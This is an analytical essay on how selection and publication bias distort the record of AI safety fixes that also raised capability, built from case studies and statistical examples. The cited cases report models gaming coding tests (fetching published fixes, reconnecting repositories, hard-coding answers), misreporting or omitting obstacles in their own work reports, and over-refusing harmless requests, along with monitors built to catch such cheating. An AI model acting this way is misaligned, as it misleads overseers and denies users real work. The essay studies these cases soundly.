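# Selection and publication bias in reported cases where AI safety fixes also improved capability

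## What is being counted, and how a safety fix becomes a reported case

A safety fix is a change made to an AI system to reduce a specified harmful or unwanted behaviour, such as retraining a model to stop deceiving users or adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Safety fixes can make a model perform worse, but developers and researchers have published cases where the safer model also did its work better. Those cases may not be typical, because a company has stronger commercial reasons to release and publicise a change that improves its product than one that makes it worse. Selection bias occurs when the cases we see differ systematically from the cases we want to know about. It is called publication bias when the difference arises because some results are more likely to be published than others.

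*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a good example. Alibaba's Qwen team was using reinforcement learning to train a model called Qwen-Turbo to repair software. In this kind of training, a program scores each attempt at a task, and behaviour that scores well becomes more frequent. Here the score depended on whether the repaired code passed a set of tests. Qwen-Turbo found ways to pass without working out the repair itself, such as looking up the fix that human programmers had already published. This is usually called reward hacking, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes as a strategy that scores highly without being the behaviour anyone intended.

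The team then added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt (commands, network access, files opened) and lowers the reward for steps that match a list of known forms of cheating. The team kept extending the list as new forms appeared. They compared Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) of real software bugs. On average, passes that involved cheating fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

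So the model became more honest and, for anyone who wants a bug repaired, more useful. That makes the monitor a joint gain, which is a safety fix that improves its safety measure and also raises capability. Capability means how well a model does the tasks users or developers want done, as measured by stated tests. Whether the monitor counts as a joint gain depends on the measure used, because the raw pass rate, which includes both clean and hacked passes, fell from about 68.8% to 61.1%.

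Xiaomi's report on its coding model, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), includes a similar comparison. An automatic grader compared several attempts at the same task, favoured the better solutions among those that passed, and cancelled the reward of any that relied on a leaked answer. The pass rate kept improving through step 52 of training when the grader was used. In training without it, the improvement was hard to sustain and the model increasingly used workarounds such as relaxing the checks in the code. It is debatable whether this is a safety fix, since the grader mostly rewards good workmanship.

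A list of twenty cases like these would show that joint gains exist, and reading it closely might show how they come about. It could not show how common they are, because nobody has recorded how many fixes people tried.

### Five stages from problem to publication

A fix can appear on such a list only after somebody finds a problem. The Qwen Team found one by running an automated review of its model's attempts. In 4.32% of them the model had fetched a ready-made solution, and those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. Developers look harder for some problems than for others. Cheating on code tests gets attention because it spoils training and annoys paying customers, and fixing it could easily improve the product. Some selection may therefore happen before anyone has tried a fix. Cheating also remains a problem in the industry. Gray Swan, a safety start-up, recently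 found a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and double-digit rates for models from several other companies, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

Next, people try candidate fixes, usually more than one. Cao and colleagues (2026) describe earlier attempts at the same problem in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*. They first removed from each code repository the links and labels that a model could use to reach later versions of the code, which contained the answer. Later in training the model found other routes, such as reconnecting the repository to GitHub. Cutting off the network altogether would have stopped that, but the team judged it unreasonable because a coding agent needs the network to install packages and read documentation. They settled on a rule that blocks any command combining a repository link with a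 network tool and tells the model why. By their own manual inspection, this nearly eliminated the cheating. Of the three candidates, one fell short, one was never used and one succeeded, and a reader collecting success stories would record only the last.

Next, the developer measures the fix's effects. The cleanest design trains the same model twice, with and without the fix, but developers' own reports often have to rely on weaker comparisons. Anthropic's 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives average falls of 67% and 69% in hard-coding, which means writing the expected test answers straight into the program, relative to Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Anthropic had improved its monitoring, repaired its training environments and adjusted the reward signal while building a new generation of models, so these figures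 don't show which change caused the falls or how any one of them affected capability. One could count the result as one joint gain, as several, or as none. Reported figures can also change. A footnote in the same document corrects one of Opus 4's cheating rates from 5% to 19%.

The fourth stage is adoption, and the adoption filter is the set of decisions about which tested fixes go into use. The network cut-off that Cao and colleagues turned down shows that a fix can work and still be rejected because of the burden it would put on users. A fix may also be dropped because it conflicts with another safety goal. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) somewhat less well than its predecessor, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks Anthropic had probably removed some training against prompt injection to avoid teaching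 the model dishonesty.

Finally, the disclosure filter consists of the decisions about which results become public. It applies to individual measurements as well as whole fixes, since a developer can announce that a change reduced some harm and leave out its effect on performance. Disclosure does not always go with adoption, since a laboratory may publish a fix that it never ships or ship one that it never describes.

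Companies do publish some unflattering results. In its system card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI admits that the new models more often left known obstacles out of reports on their own work, and that their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) slipped during development. But these admissions describe the state of a model. They don't show which fixes the company tried and dropped, which we would need to know to estimate how often safety fixes also improve capability.

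### What can happen to capability

Developers apply most of these fixes after a model's main training. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is trained further to give answers the second scores highly. Either procedure can disturb skills the model already had.

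Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, put the loss into a formula:

Δ = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

Here Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, measured before and after safety training. They call Δ the alignment tax. They trace part of it to interference, in which the adjustments that teach safety overlap with ones that support general skill, and they allow for other causes, such as the choice of data, a badly specified training goal or a model that learns to refuse too readily. The EA Forum's entry on the term defines the tax (some writers say "safety tax") more broadly as any additional cost of making an AI system aligned, so it includes time and money as well as test scores. The same entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with dividing the possible responses into finding ways to get developers to pay the tax and finding ways to shrink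 it.

A fix that works on its safety target can affect capability in three ways. Capability may rise, so that Δ is negative and the fix is a joint gain. It may stay within a stated margin of where it was. Or it may fall, which makes the change a trade-off fix. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example of a fall. Training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a full set of human preference data raised its alignment score from 61.64 to 65.40 and lowered its average on five general benchmarks from 76.86 to 71.51. The data was about helpfulness, so this is a safety fix only in a loose sense. Training on a random subset of the data raised the alignment score nearly as much, to 64.80, and lowered the general average less, to 74.77.

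The choice of margin can change how a result is classified. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can make models misbehave, treats a capability drop of more than 5 percentage points as a warning sign when misbehaviour rises with it. By that threshold, in the Llama example, the full data set's loss of 5.35 points counts as a fall, while the random selection's loss of 2.09 points counts as no real change. With a margin of one point, both count as falls.

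Other researchers use a statistical margin. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, rejected a safety method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one capability benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches demonstrable damage, but it becomes more lenient as the test gets smaller and noisier, because the interval widens. A method can therefore pass the check and still have reduced capability.

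A trade-off fix may also reduce use or revenue without reducing capability. A familiar example is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The model may know as much about chemistry or programming as before and score the same on benchmarks, but the user gets no answer. If the stated tests include such requests, over-refusal shows up as lost capability. If they don't, it shows up only in how people use the product. A safety check that slows every answer could also drive customers away without changing any test score.

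A score can also fall without any loss of ability. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that models were looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking one website that hosted many of the benchmarks only removed access to answers, but it cut measured performance by about 15%.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

How often safety fixes also improve capability depends on what one counts. The joint-gain rate is the share of fixes in a stated set that improve both safety and capability, but people often leave the set unstated. One can count every fix that anyone attempted, count only the fixes that developers adopted, or check whether each problem had at least one fix that was a joint gain.

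Suppose each attempted fix has a 20% chance of being a joint gain, independently of the others, and a developer makes five attempts at each problem. The chance that none of the five is a joint gain is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, so the chance of at least one is about 67%. Over 100 problems, the developer makes 500 attempts and can expect 100 joint gains. These fall on only about 67 problems, because some problems get two or more.

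| Rate | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempted fix | joint gains ÷ all fixes tried | 20% |
| Per problem | problems with at least one joint gain ÷ all problems | 67% |
| Per adopted fix | joint gains in use ÷ all fixes in use | depends on what the developer ships |

Both 20% and 67% are correct. An engineer wondering whether the next idea will improve capability as well as safety needs the 20%, while a regulator asking whether companies could usually find a fix that doesn't reduce capability if they kept looking needs something closer to the 67%. The rate per adopted fix could be higher still. If the developer uses a joint gain wherever it has one and leaves the other 33 problems alone, every fix in use is a joint gain, even though four in five attempts were not.

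Anyone defining the set also has to decide whether to include fixes that fail to improve safety. If half of the 500 attempts fail this way, joint gains make up 20% of all attempts but 40% of the fixes that work.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods to counter ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents produced 1,601 methods. Against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes, 98% of the methods were versions of one approach. Five near-copies of an idea tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, five attempts would be no more likely to produce a success than one, and the per-problem rate would stay at 20%. But the agents could also read one another's results and build on what had worked, which makes later attempts better.

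The same study shows roughly how the per-problem rate changes with effort. It used a looser standard than a joint gain, since a method had to improve every safety benchmark it targeted but only pass the capability check. Experienced human researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, a little over four per problem, with no chance to revise them. At least one idea met the standard on four of the seven. The AI agents, with roughly 150 scored methods per problem, met it on all seven. Part of that difference must come from the agents' chance to learn as they went, and Chen and colleagues warn that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. Still, someone who saw only the winning method for each problem would see success every time and could not tell that each winner was selected from well over a hundred methods.

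## The view that safety and performance usually improve together

Many public reports describe safety fixes that also improved capability, and the simplest explanation is that this happens often. On this view, an unsafe model is usually also a poor product, so fixing one problem tends to fix the other.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for this view at length. Discussions of the alignment tax had usually treated zero as the best possible outcome. The post describes a better one, in which an AI system is "rendered more competent/performant/capable by virtue of its alignment properties". It argues that commercial pressure towards more capable AI is too strong to resist, so a safety technique has the best chance of being adopted if companies would want it anyway.

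The post's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes models less toxic and better at tasks and conversation. All the leading laboratories use it, and the writers doubt they do so out of concern for humanity. They add that alignment has made virtually all frontier models more capable, and that GPT-4 is far more useful than GPT-4-base, the version without this later training. The claim about frontier models is the closest the post comes to saying how often safety fixes improve capability. It concerns models that companies released, so at most it tells us how often the fixes that companies adopted also improved capability.

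The other examples are weaker. The writers credit process supervision, which means rewarding each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer, with making OpenAI's o1 models four times better on a jailbreak test. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that o1 used it. The writers also hope that building something like empathy into AI systems would help with both goals, but they offer no measurements. In their survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, but a researcher could disagree with that and still think joint gains are rare. The writers call the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic".

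### Objections in the comments

The first commenter objected that the people comparing answers in RLHF tend to reward helpfulness and harmlessness at once, so the finished model improves on both. The commenter very much doubted that capability would suffer if a company told these people to reward helpfulness alone, and thought it would probably rise, since users often complain about refusals. If so, we should compare a helpful and harmless model with one trained only to be helpful, rather than with the raw model.

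The writers replied that some techniques can serve either safety or performance, depending on how they're used, while others improve both by their nature. They put RLHF in the second group because even laboratories with little interest in alignment have adopted it. I don't think this answers the objection, because such a laboratory would adopt RLHF just to make its models more helpful.

Another commenter pointed out that a safety fix that raises capability still costs something if a laboratory could buy the same capability more cheaply some other way. The writers replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to get certain capabilities. This is possible, but they gave no cost estimates.

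Another commenter argued that safety work could, on average, make today's products more useful even if a very powerful AI remained harder to build safely than dangerously, and the writers agreed. So even if safety fixes often improved capability, that would not show that making a very powerful AI safe adds little difficulty.

### What the early experiments found

The post relies on experiments from 2021 and 2022, whose results are more mixed than the slogan implies. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that the benefits of modest alignment interventions grew with model size. It also found that the interventions did not compromise the performance of large models, which is a weaker result than an improvement in performance.

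*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English.

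The team tried two remedies. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point lost much of the improvement and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing some of the original training text back in worked better. It reduced the losses on all of these tests and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, and people liked the answers about as much as before. The model still lagged behind GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Whether InstructGPT was a joint gain therefore depends on whether it is judged by customers' preferences or by those three benchmarks. The main RLHF run needed little extra computation, less than 2% of what had gone into GPT-3.

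*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, makes the clearest early claim of a gain. The team trained models of many sizes and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks. Small models got worse, which the team called a severe alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got better when the prompt included no worked examples, which the team called an alignment bonus, and stayed about the same when it included a few. A few examples already show a raw model how to respond, so I suspect that much of the bonus came from interpreting the request better and little from new knowledge or from harmlessness.

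There are two other reasons to be cautious about the contrast between small and large models. Bai and colleagues collected their human feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited the large models better. Their multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

The team also found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A preference model (the one that predicts people's choices in RLHF) trained only on harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance at judging helpfulness, and the reverse was also true. Early versions of the assistant learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The team partly solved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The conflict also seemed to be weaker in larger models. When the team multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness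 fell by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

### How a safety fix could improve performance

The most convincing mechanism is that one defect can harm both safety and performance. Qwen-Turbo's cheating is the obvious example. While cheating earned the full reward, training reinforced it. Once the monitor lowered that reward, real solutions earned more, so training probably reinforced those instead.

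The same reasoning covers a model that ignores instructions or falsely reports that it has finished a job. An agent that deletes files after the user told it not to is unsafe and has also done the job badly. A false report deceives the user, who still doesn't have the work. But this reasoning only applies where users dislike the behaviour that the fix removes, so it doesn't cover requests that the user wants the model to fulfil and the developer wants it to refuse.

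Safety data can also improve general performance, because an answer that separates what is known from what is guessed, or works within awkward constraints, is a useful example of how to think about other problems. Bai and colleagues took models that had already specialised in code and gave them helpful-and-harmless training that included no programming data. The models' programming scores rose. They presume this was because the models had become better at following instructions. Again, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the harmlessness training.

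Finally, people can give more work to a model they trust. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model designed for long-running tasks after it showed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI then built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of its whole course of action and gave users more control, before restoring limited access. These fixes were valuable because they allowed the model to be used again, even if they didn't make it more capable. They would count as a joint gain in safety and capability only if the model also improved on a stated test of capability.

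### Two recent experiments

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence for the view. The OpenAI researchers wrote artificial conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits.

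The model with the new training did better than the standard model on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In one example, a user wanted to improve a program that detects abusive comments, and the tests required only a high score. The standard model suggested making the program report a fixed score without training anything, while the model with the new training suggested building a real classifier.

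All 53 evaluations tested the same fix, so they count as one case in any tally of fixes. They also mainly measure safety and health behaviour, including deception, scheming, reward hacking and support for people with mental health problems. Some of the health tests reward medical accuracy, which is a kind of capability, but the 53 evaluations as a whole do not test general ability. The result of 44 out of 53 is therefore not a joint-gain rate of 83%.

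Jagadeesh and colleagues tested general ability separately:

| Test | Standard training | With 5% trait data | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

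The gains in science and software engineering are clear, but the other two could be noise. This counts as a joint gain under the definition used here, and the matched comparison is much stronger evidence than a comparison between successive products would be. One drawback is that refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The extra refusals don't account for the safety results, because the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team looked only at questions both models had answered.

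The experiment doesn't show how much of the capability gain came from safety. The team trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative safety and health evaluations, so the reward for good traits did matter for safety. But the capability results don't include the third model, so the gains in science and software might have come from the conversations themselves, some of which dealt with mathematics, engineering and scientific research. The fifteen traits also include "dense usefulness", meaning a lot of practical value in a short answer, which sounds to me more like capability than safety.

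Jagadeesh and colleagues also report that a promising earlier result partly inspired the project. Beneficial training on health conversations alone had improved behaviour in unrelated areas, which surprised them. Following up a good result is reasonable, but it means the project is not a random sample of the safety fixes OpenAI might have tried.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports gains from a different kind of safety training. The study trained three small reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Its main comparison of safety and reasoning covers two of them, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Developers usually make such models safer with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a set of safe answers. Jia and colleagues instead let the model write its own answers to the safety prompts and scored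 them with a separate reward model.

On the DeepSeek model, this raised the score on AttaQ, a set of hostile questions, from 0.37 to 0.78. The score on AIR-Bench, which counts refusals of risky requests, rose from 0.26 to 0.66. All four reasoning scores rose too. The largest gain, about one problem out of 30, was on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, where the score went from 46.30% to 49.53%. On Qwen3-8B, both safety scores and two contest scores also rose, but a general mathematics score stayed the same and GPQA fell from 59.53% to 58.33%. None of the four reasoning tests would show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests.

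They attribute the difference between the methods to how uncertain each model is about its next word when it reflects, such as after writing "wait" or "hmm". Their method reduced this uncertainty on dangerous prompts and left it nearly unchanged on mathematics, while fine-tuning reduced it on both. They infer that fine-tuning discourages the exploration that hard problems need. But they measured the effect on mathematics using the 2024 AIME problems, on which the fine-tuned model scored 46.88%, slightly above the original. This explanation for the gains therefore looks shaky, though the gains themselves may be real.

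### A geometric theory

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to work out mathematically when making a model safer must make it less capable. A language model represents its input internally as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in certain other directions makes the model more capable. Training can move the point only a limited distance.

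The tax rate, written τ, measures how far the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions. All combinations of the capability directions make up the capability subspace. An arrow of length one pointing in the safety direction casts a shadow on this subspace, and τ is the square of the shadow's length. It ranges from 0, when the arrow is at right angles to the subspace, to 1, when the arrow lies entirely within it.

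In a two-dimensional example, capability improves as the point moves right, so the capability direction is (1, 0), and training moves the point a distance of 1. If the safety direction is at 60° to the capability direction, it is (0.50, 0.87). Its shadow on the horizontal axis has length 0.50, so τ is 0.25. If the angle is 120°, the safety direction is (−0.50, 0.87). Its shadow now points left but has the same length, so τ is still 0.25. A move's effect on safety is its dot product with the safety direction, which is calculated by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results.

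| Angle | τ | Move | Change in safety | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | straight up | +0.87 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | along the safety direction | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 120° | 0.25 | straight up | +0.87 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | along the safety direction | +1.00 | −0.50 |

So the theory allows a safety change to improve capability as well as leave it unchanged. Young includes a result called "negative tax", in which a change that improves capability also moves the model partway towards safety. The name "tax rate" is misleading, though, because squaring removes the sign, so a τ of 0.25 describes both a joint gain at 60° and a trade-off at 120°. In the theory's own equation, safety and capability rise together when the angle is near 0°, and the hard case is an angle near 180°. Young nevertheless describes an angle near 0° as the hardest case, where a gain in safety brings an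 almost equal loss of capability.

The more helpful result is that training that avoids any change in capability can still achieve √(1 − τ) of the largest possible safety improvement, which is 87% in the example. Young also argues that some of the overlap exists only because a small model must pack many features into few dimensions. That part should shrink in larger models, which would fit what Bai and colleagues saw. Other overlaps would remain at any size. For example, knowing advanced chemistry may be inseparable from knowing how to make dangerous compounds.

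None of this supports the claim that safety and performance usually improve together. If the directions were random, as Young assumes for unrelated features, positive and negative overlaps would be equally common. Young leaves it to future work to measure which is more common in real models. The theory also covers only small changes to a model and assumes that safety and capability behave like straight directions.

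### The argument from engineering search

A sceptic can accept all these cases and still say that companies adopt and publicise the fixes that happened to improve their products. The best reply is that engineers are supposed to select for fixes like these. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", where the tax is lost performance, so developers keep looking until they find a technique that loses little. An aircraft maker's catalogue lists only designs that fly, and nobody takes this as evidence that flight is rare. A record full of joint gains may likewise show that developers succeed in finding fixes that improve both safety and performance.

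There is something to this. InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant both began with a version that gave up too much, and both teams found a better one. The results in *Beyond SFT* let us put rough numbers on the process, because Jia and colleagues tested five methods on both the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B. Here I have averaged the four reasoning scores and subtracted the original model's average:

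| Method | DeepSeek model: safety | Reasoning (points) | Qwen3-8B: safety | Reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | better | +1.4 | better | +0.8 |
| Fine-tuning on STAR-1 data | better | 0.0 | better | +0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on R2D-R1 data | better | −3.9 | better | −7.8 |
| Preference training (CPO) | better | −2.5 | better | −2.8 |
| Fine-tuning on SafeChain data | no better | −1.8 | worse | −3.0 |

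With a margin of one point, only one of the ten attempts is a joint gain, so the rate per attempted fix is 10%. Of the other nine, three leave reasoning about where it was, four are trade-off fixes and two fail to improve safety. If each model counts as a separate problem, the rate per problem is 50%, and so is the rate per adopted fix for a developer who adopts the best method for each model. If any rise in the average counts, the rate per attempt is 40% and the other two rates are 100%. The ten attempts are not a random sample, because four of the five methods were baselines that the new one was meant to beat, but they show how a modest rate per attempt can become a high rate per problem.

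The reply can therefore support the per-problem rate but not the per-attempt rate. The search also takes time and money. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of producing a joint gain, a developer needs 11 attempts to have at least a 90% chance of finding one. If the chance is 5%, the developer needs 45. Under the broad definition of the alignment tax, the failed attempts are part of the tax even when the final model loses no performance.

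A developer who wants to avoid losing customers can stop improving a safety fix once the performance loss is small enough, even if there is no gain, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT while three benchmarks still lagged. The engineering argument therefore better supports the claim that developers can usually keep the performance loss from safety small than the claim that safety usually improves performance.

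Even the per-problem rate can't be calculated from the public record, because the record doesn't show how many problems developers faced. In the earlier example, five attempts with a 20% chance each produced joint gains on about 67 problems out of 100. With a 5% chance, five attempts would succeed on only about 23 problems in 100, but a developer who faced 300 problems would still have about 68 successes to publish, so the two lists would look almost the same. Some problems may also have no joint gain to find, as with Young's example of chemistry, and these would never appear on such a list however long developers searched.

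## The view that selection creates much of the pattern

According to the selection view, the public record leaves out nearly every problem without a joint gain, so it would look encouraging even if joint gains were rare. Companies' commercial incentives make joint gains more likely to be published than trade-off fixes, so joint gains make up a larger share of the published cases than of the fixes people tried. This can be true even if every reported case is accurate. The monitor may really have made Qwen-Turbo both more honest and better at repairing software, while a dozen fixes that made other models worse went unpublished.

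### Two worlds with the same record

The argument comes down to one formula. Take only the effective fixes, meaning those that improve their safety measure, and suppose that J of them are joint gains and T are trade-off fixes that lower capability. Let a be the chance that a joint gain becomes public and b the chance that a trade-off fix does. The record will then contain about a × J joint gains and b × T trade-off fixes, so a reader sees these odds:

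(a × J) ÷ (b × T) = (J ÷ T) × (a ÷ b)

Among reported fixes, the odds of a joint gain rather than a trade-off equal the odds among all fixes multiplied by the chance that a joint gain is reported, divided by the chance that a trade-off is reported.

In a hypothetical World A, developers have made 100 effective fixes, of which 20 raise capability, 30 leave it unchanged and 50 lower it. They report 60% of the fixes that raise capability, 20% of those that leave it unchanged and 4% of those that lower it. In World B, developers are better at finding fixes that also raise capability, and they have no preference about what they report. Of their fixes, 60 raise capability, 30 leave it unchanged and 10 lower it, and each has a 20% chance of becoming public.

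| Effect on capability | World A: fixes | World A: chance of report | World B: fixes | World B: chance of report | Expected in the record, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 20 | 60% | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Unchanged | 30 | 20% | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Falls | 50 | 4% | 10 | 20% | 2 |

In both worlds, joint gains make up 12 of the 20 published cases, or 60%. That is the true rate in World B and three times the true rate in World A. The formula gives the same result. In World A, the true odds of a joint gain against a trade-off fix are 20 to 50, or 0.4, and developers are 15 times as likely to report a joint gain, so the reported odds are 0.4 × 15 = 6. In World B, the true odds are already 6 and developers are equally likely to report either kind of fix, so the reported odds are also 6.

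Two milder preferences can combine to produce a ratio of 15. Suppose developers in World A publish only fixes that they have adopted. If they adopt 80% of joint gains and 20% of trade-off fixes, joint gains are 4 times as likely to be adopted. If they then describe 75% of the joint gains they adopted and 20% of the trade-off fixes, adopted joint gains are 3.75 times as likely to be disclosed. Overall, joint gains are 4 × 3.75 = 15 times as likely to be published. This can happen without anyone concealing results in bad faith, because an engineer who drops an idea that made the model worse usually moves on to other work instead of writing it up.

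Learning how secretive companies are overall wouldn't help tell the two worlds apart, because developers in both publish 20 fixes out of 100. Collecting more cases wouldn't help either. If each world had 1,000 fixes in the same proportions, both records would contain about 120 joint gains, 60 fixes with no effect on capability and 20 trade-off fixes. More cases reduce the error from having a small sample, but not the error from selection.

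So the selection view is right to warn against reading 60% off the record. It is tempting to go further and say that because the cases are selected, joint gains must be rare, but that doesn't follow, since World B fits the record as well as World A does. Even a reader who knew that there were 100 effective fixes, but knew nothing about the reporting chances, could say only that between 12 and 92 of them were joint gains. (Twelve appear in the record, and eight of the published fixes are something else.)

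By the formula, when the reported odds are 6, trade-off fixes outnumber joint gains only if developers are more than six times as likely to report a joint gain as a trade-off. Anyone who thinks joint gains are rarer needs evidence that the ratio of reporting rates is that large. The ratio could also be below 1. If developers reported 15% of joint gains and 40% of other fixes, the same record could come from 80 joint gains, 15 fixes with no effect on capability and 5 trade-off fixes. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to look at fixes that developers did not report, for example by auditing their internal records.

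### How noise can look like a gain

The formula assumes that developers know each fix's true effect on capability, but they have only a measurement, which varies by chance. Suppose a group of fixes has no effect on capability, and the test adds a random error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of one point. Half the fixes will seem to raise capability and half will seem to lower it. If developers report only the apparent gains, the average reported gain is √(2/π), or about 0.8 points. All of that gain is measurement error, which the unreported losses would have cancelled out.

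Errors on real tests can be much larger than one point. In OpenAI's experiment with 5% trait data, the 95% interval for the change in competition mathematics extended 5.9 points on either side of the estimate, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. With that much noise, fixes that had no effect on capability would show an average gain of about 2.4 points if developers published only those whose scores rose. Such selection doesn't explain OpenAI's own results, because the researchers published all four capability tests, including the two with unclear results.

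Selection on noise can also hide a real loss of capability. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, a fix that lowers capability by half a point will appear to raise it about 31% of the time, by an average of about 0.64 points. Testing several versions increases the bias. If a developer tests five versions of a fix that has no effect and reports the best score, the average reported gain is about 1.2 points.

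Requiring statistical significance reduces the number of false gains but not their size. If developers report a gain only when it exceeds 1.96 points, they will report just 2.5% of the fixes that have no effect, but those fixes will show an average gain of about 2.3 points.

Noise can also combine with selective reporting. In World A, 30 fixes leave capability unchanged. Suppose developers count any measured rise as a gain and any measured fall as a loss, and that noise doesn't change how they classify the other 70. About 15 of the 30 will look like joint gains and 15 like trade-off fixes. At World A's reporting chances, about 9 of these apparent gains and fewer than one of the apparent losses become public. The record then contains 21 apparent joint gains in about 24 cases, or 89%, although the true rate is 20%. Developers could avoid much of this by counting a rise as a gain only when it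 is clearly larger than the noise.

### Why a correlation can mislead in the opposite direction

The adoption filter can also distort the correlation between safety gains and capability gains, which may seem a more careful test than a count. This correlation measures whether, among the changes that companies made, those that help safety more also help capability more. It ranges from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, through 0, when there is no straight-line relationship, to 1, when they always rise together.

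Let X be a change's effect on safety and Y its effect on capability. Suppose X and Y are independent and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A quarter of all changes will then improve both. Now suppose a company adopts a change only when X + Y is greater than 1, because it wants enough total benefit, whether in safety or capability.

The company adopts about 24% of the changes, and about 76% of those improve both safety and capability. The other 24% of adopted changes improve one and worsen the other. Half of all the changes in this example make safety worse, so they are not effective safety fixes. Of the changes that improve safety, 50% also improve capability, compared with about 86% of those the company adopts.

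Among adopted changes, the correlation falls from 0 to about −0.62. The company adopts a change that does nothing for safety only if it raises capability by more than 1, but it can adopt a change that improves safety by 2 even if capability falls by almost 1. Adopted changes that do little for safety therefore tend to do a lot for capability, and vice versa. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

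The exact figure comes from looking at the sum, S = X + Y, and the difference, D = X − Y. Before the company chooses, S and D are independent and each has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 2. The company's rule depends only on S. It removes all the low values of S, which reduces the variance of S to about 0.47, and leaves the variance of D at 2. Because X and Y have equal variances, their correlation is:

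(variance of S − variance of D) ÷ (variance of S + variance of D) = (0.47 − 2) ÷ (0.47 + 2) ≈ −0.62

So although safety and capability are unrelated in this example, two people could study the same adopted changes and reach opposite, wrong conclusions. The one who counted cases would say that safety and capability nearly always improve together, and the one who calculated the correlation would say that they conflict.

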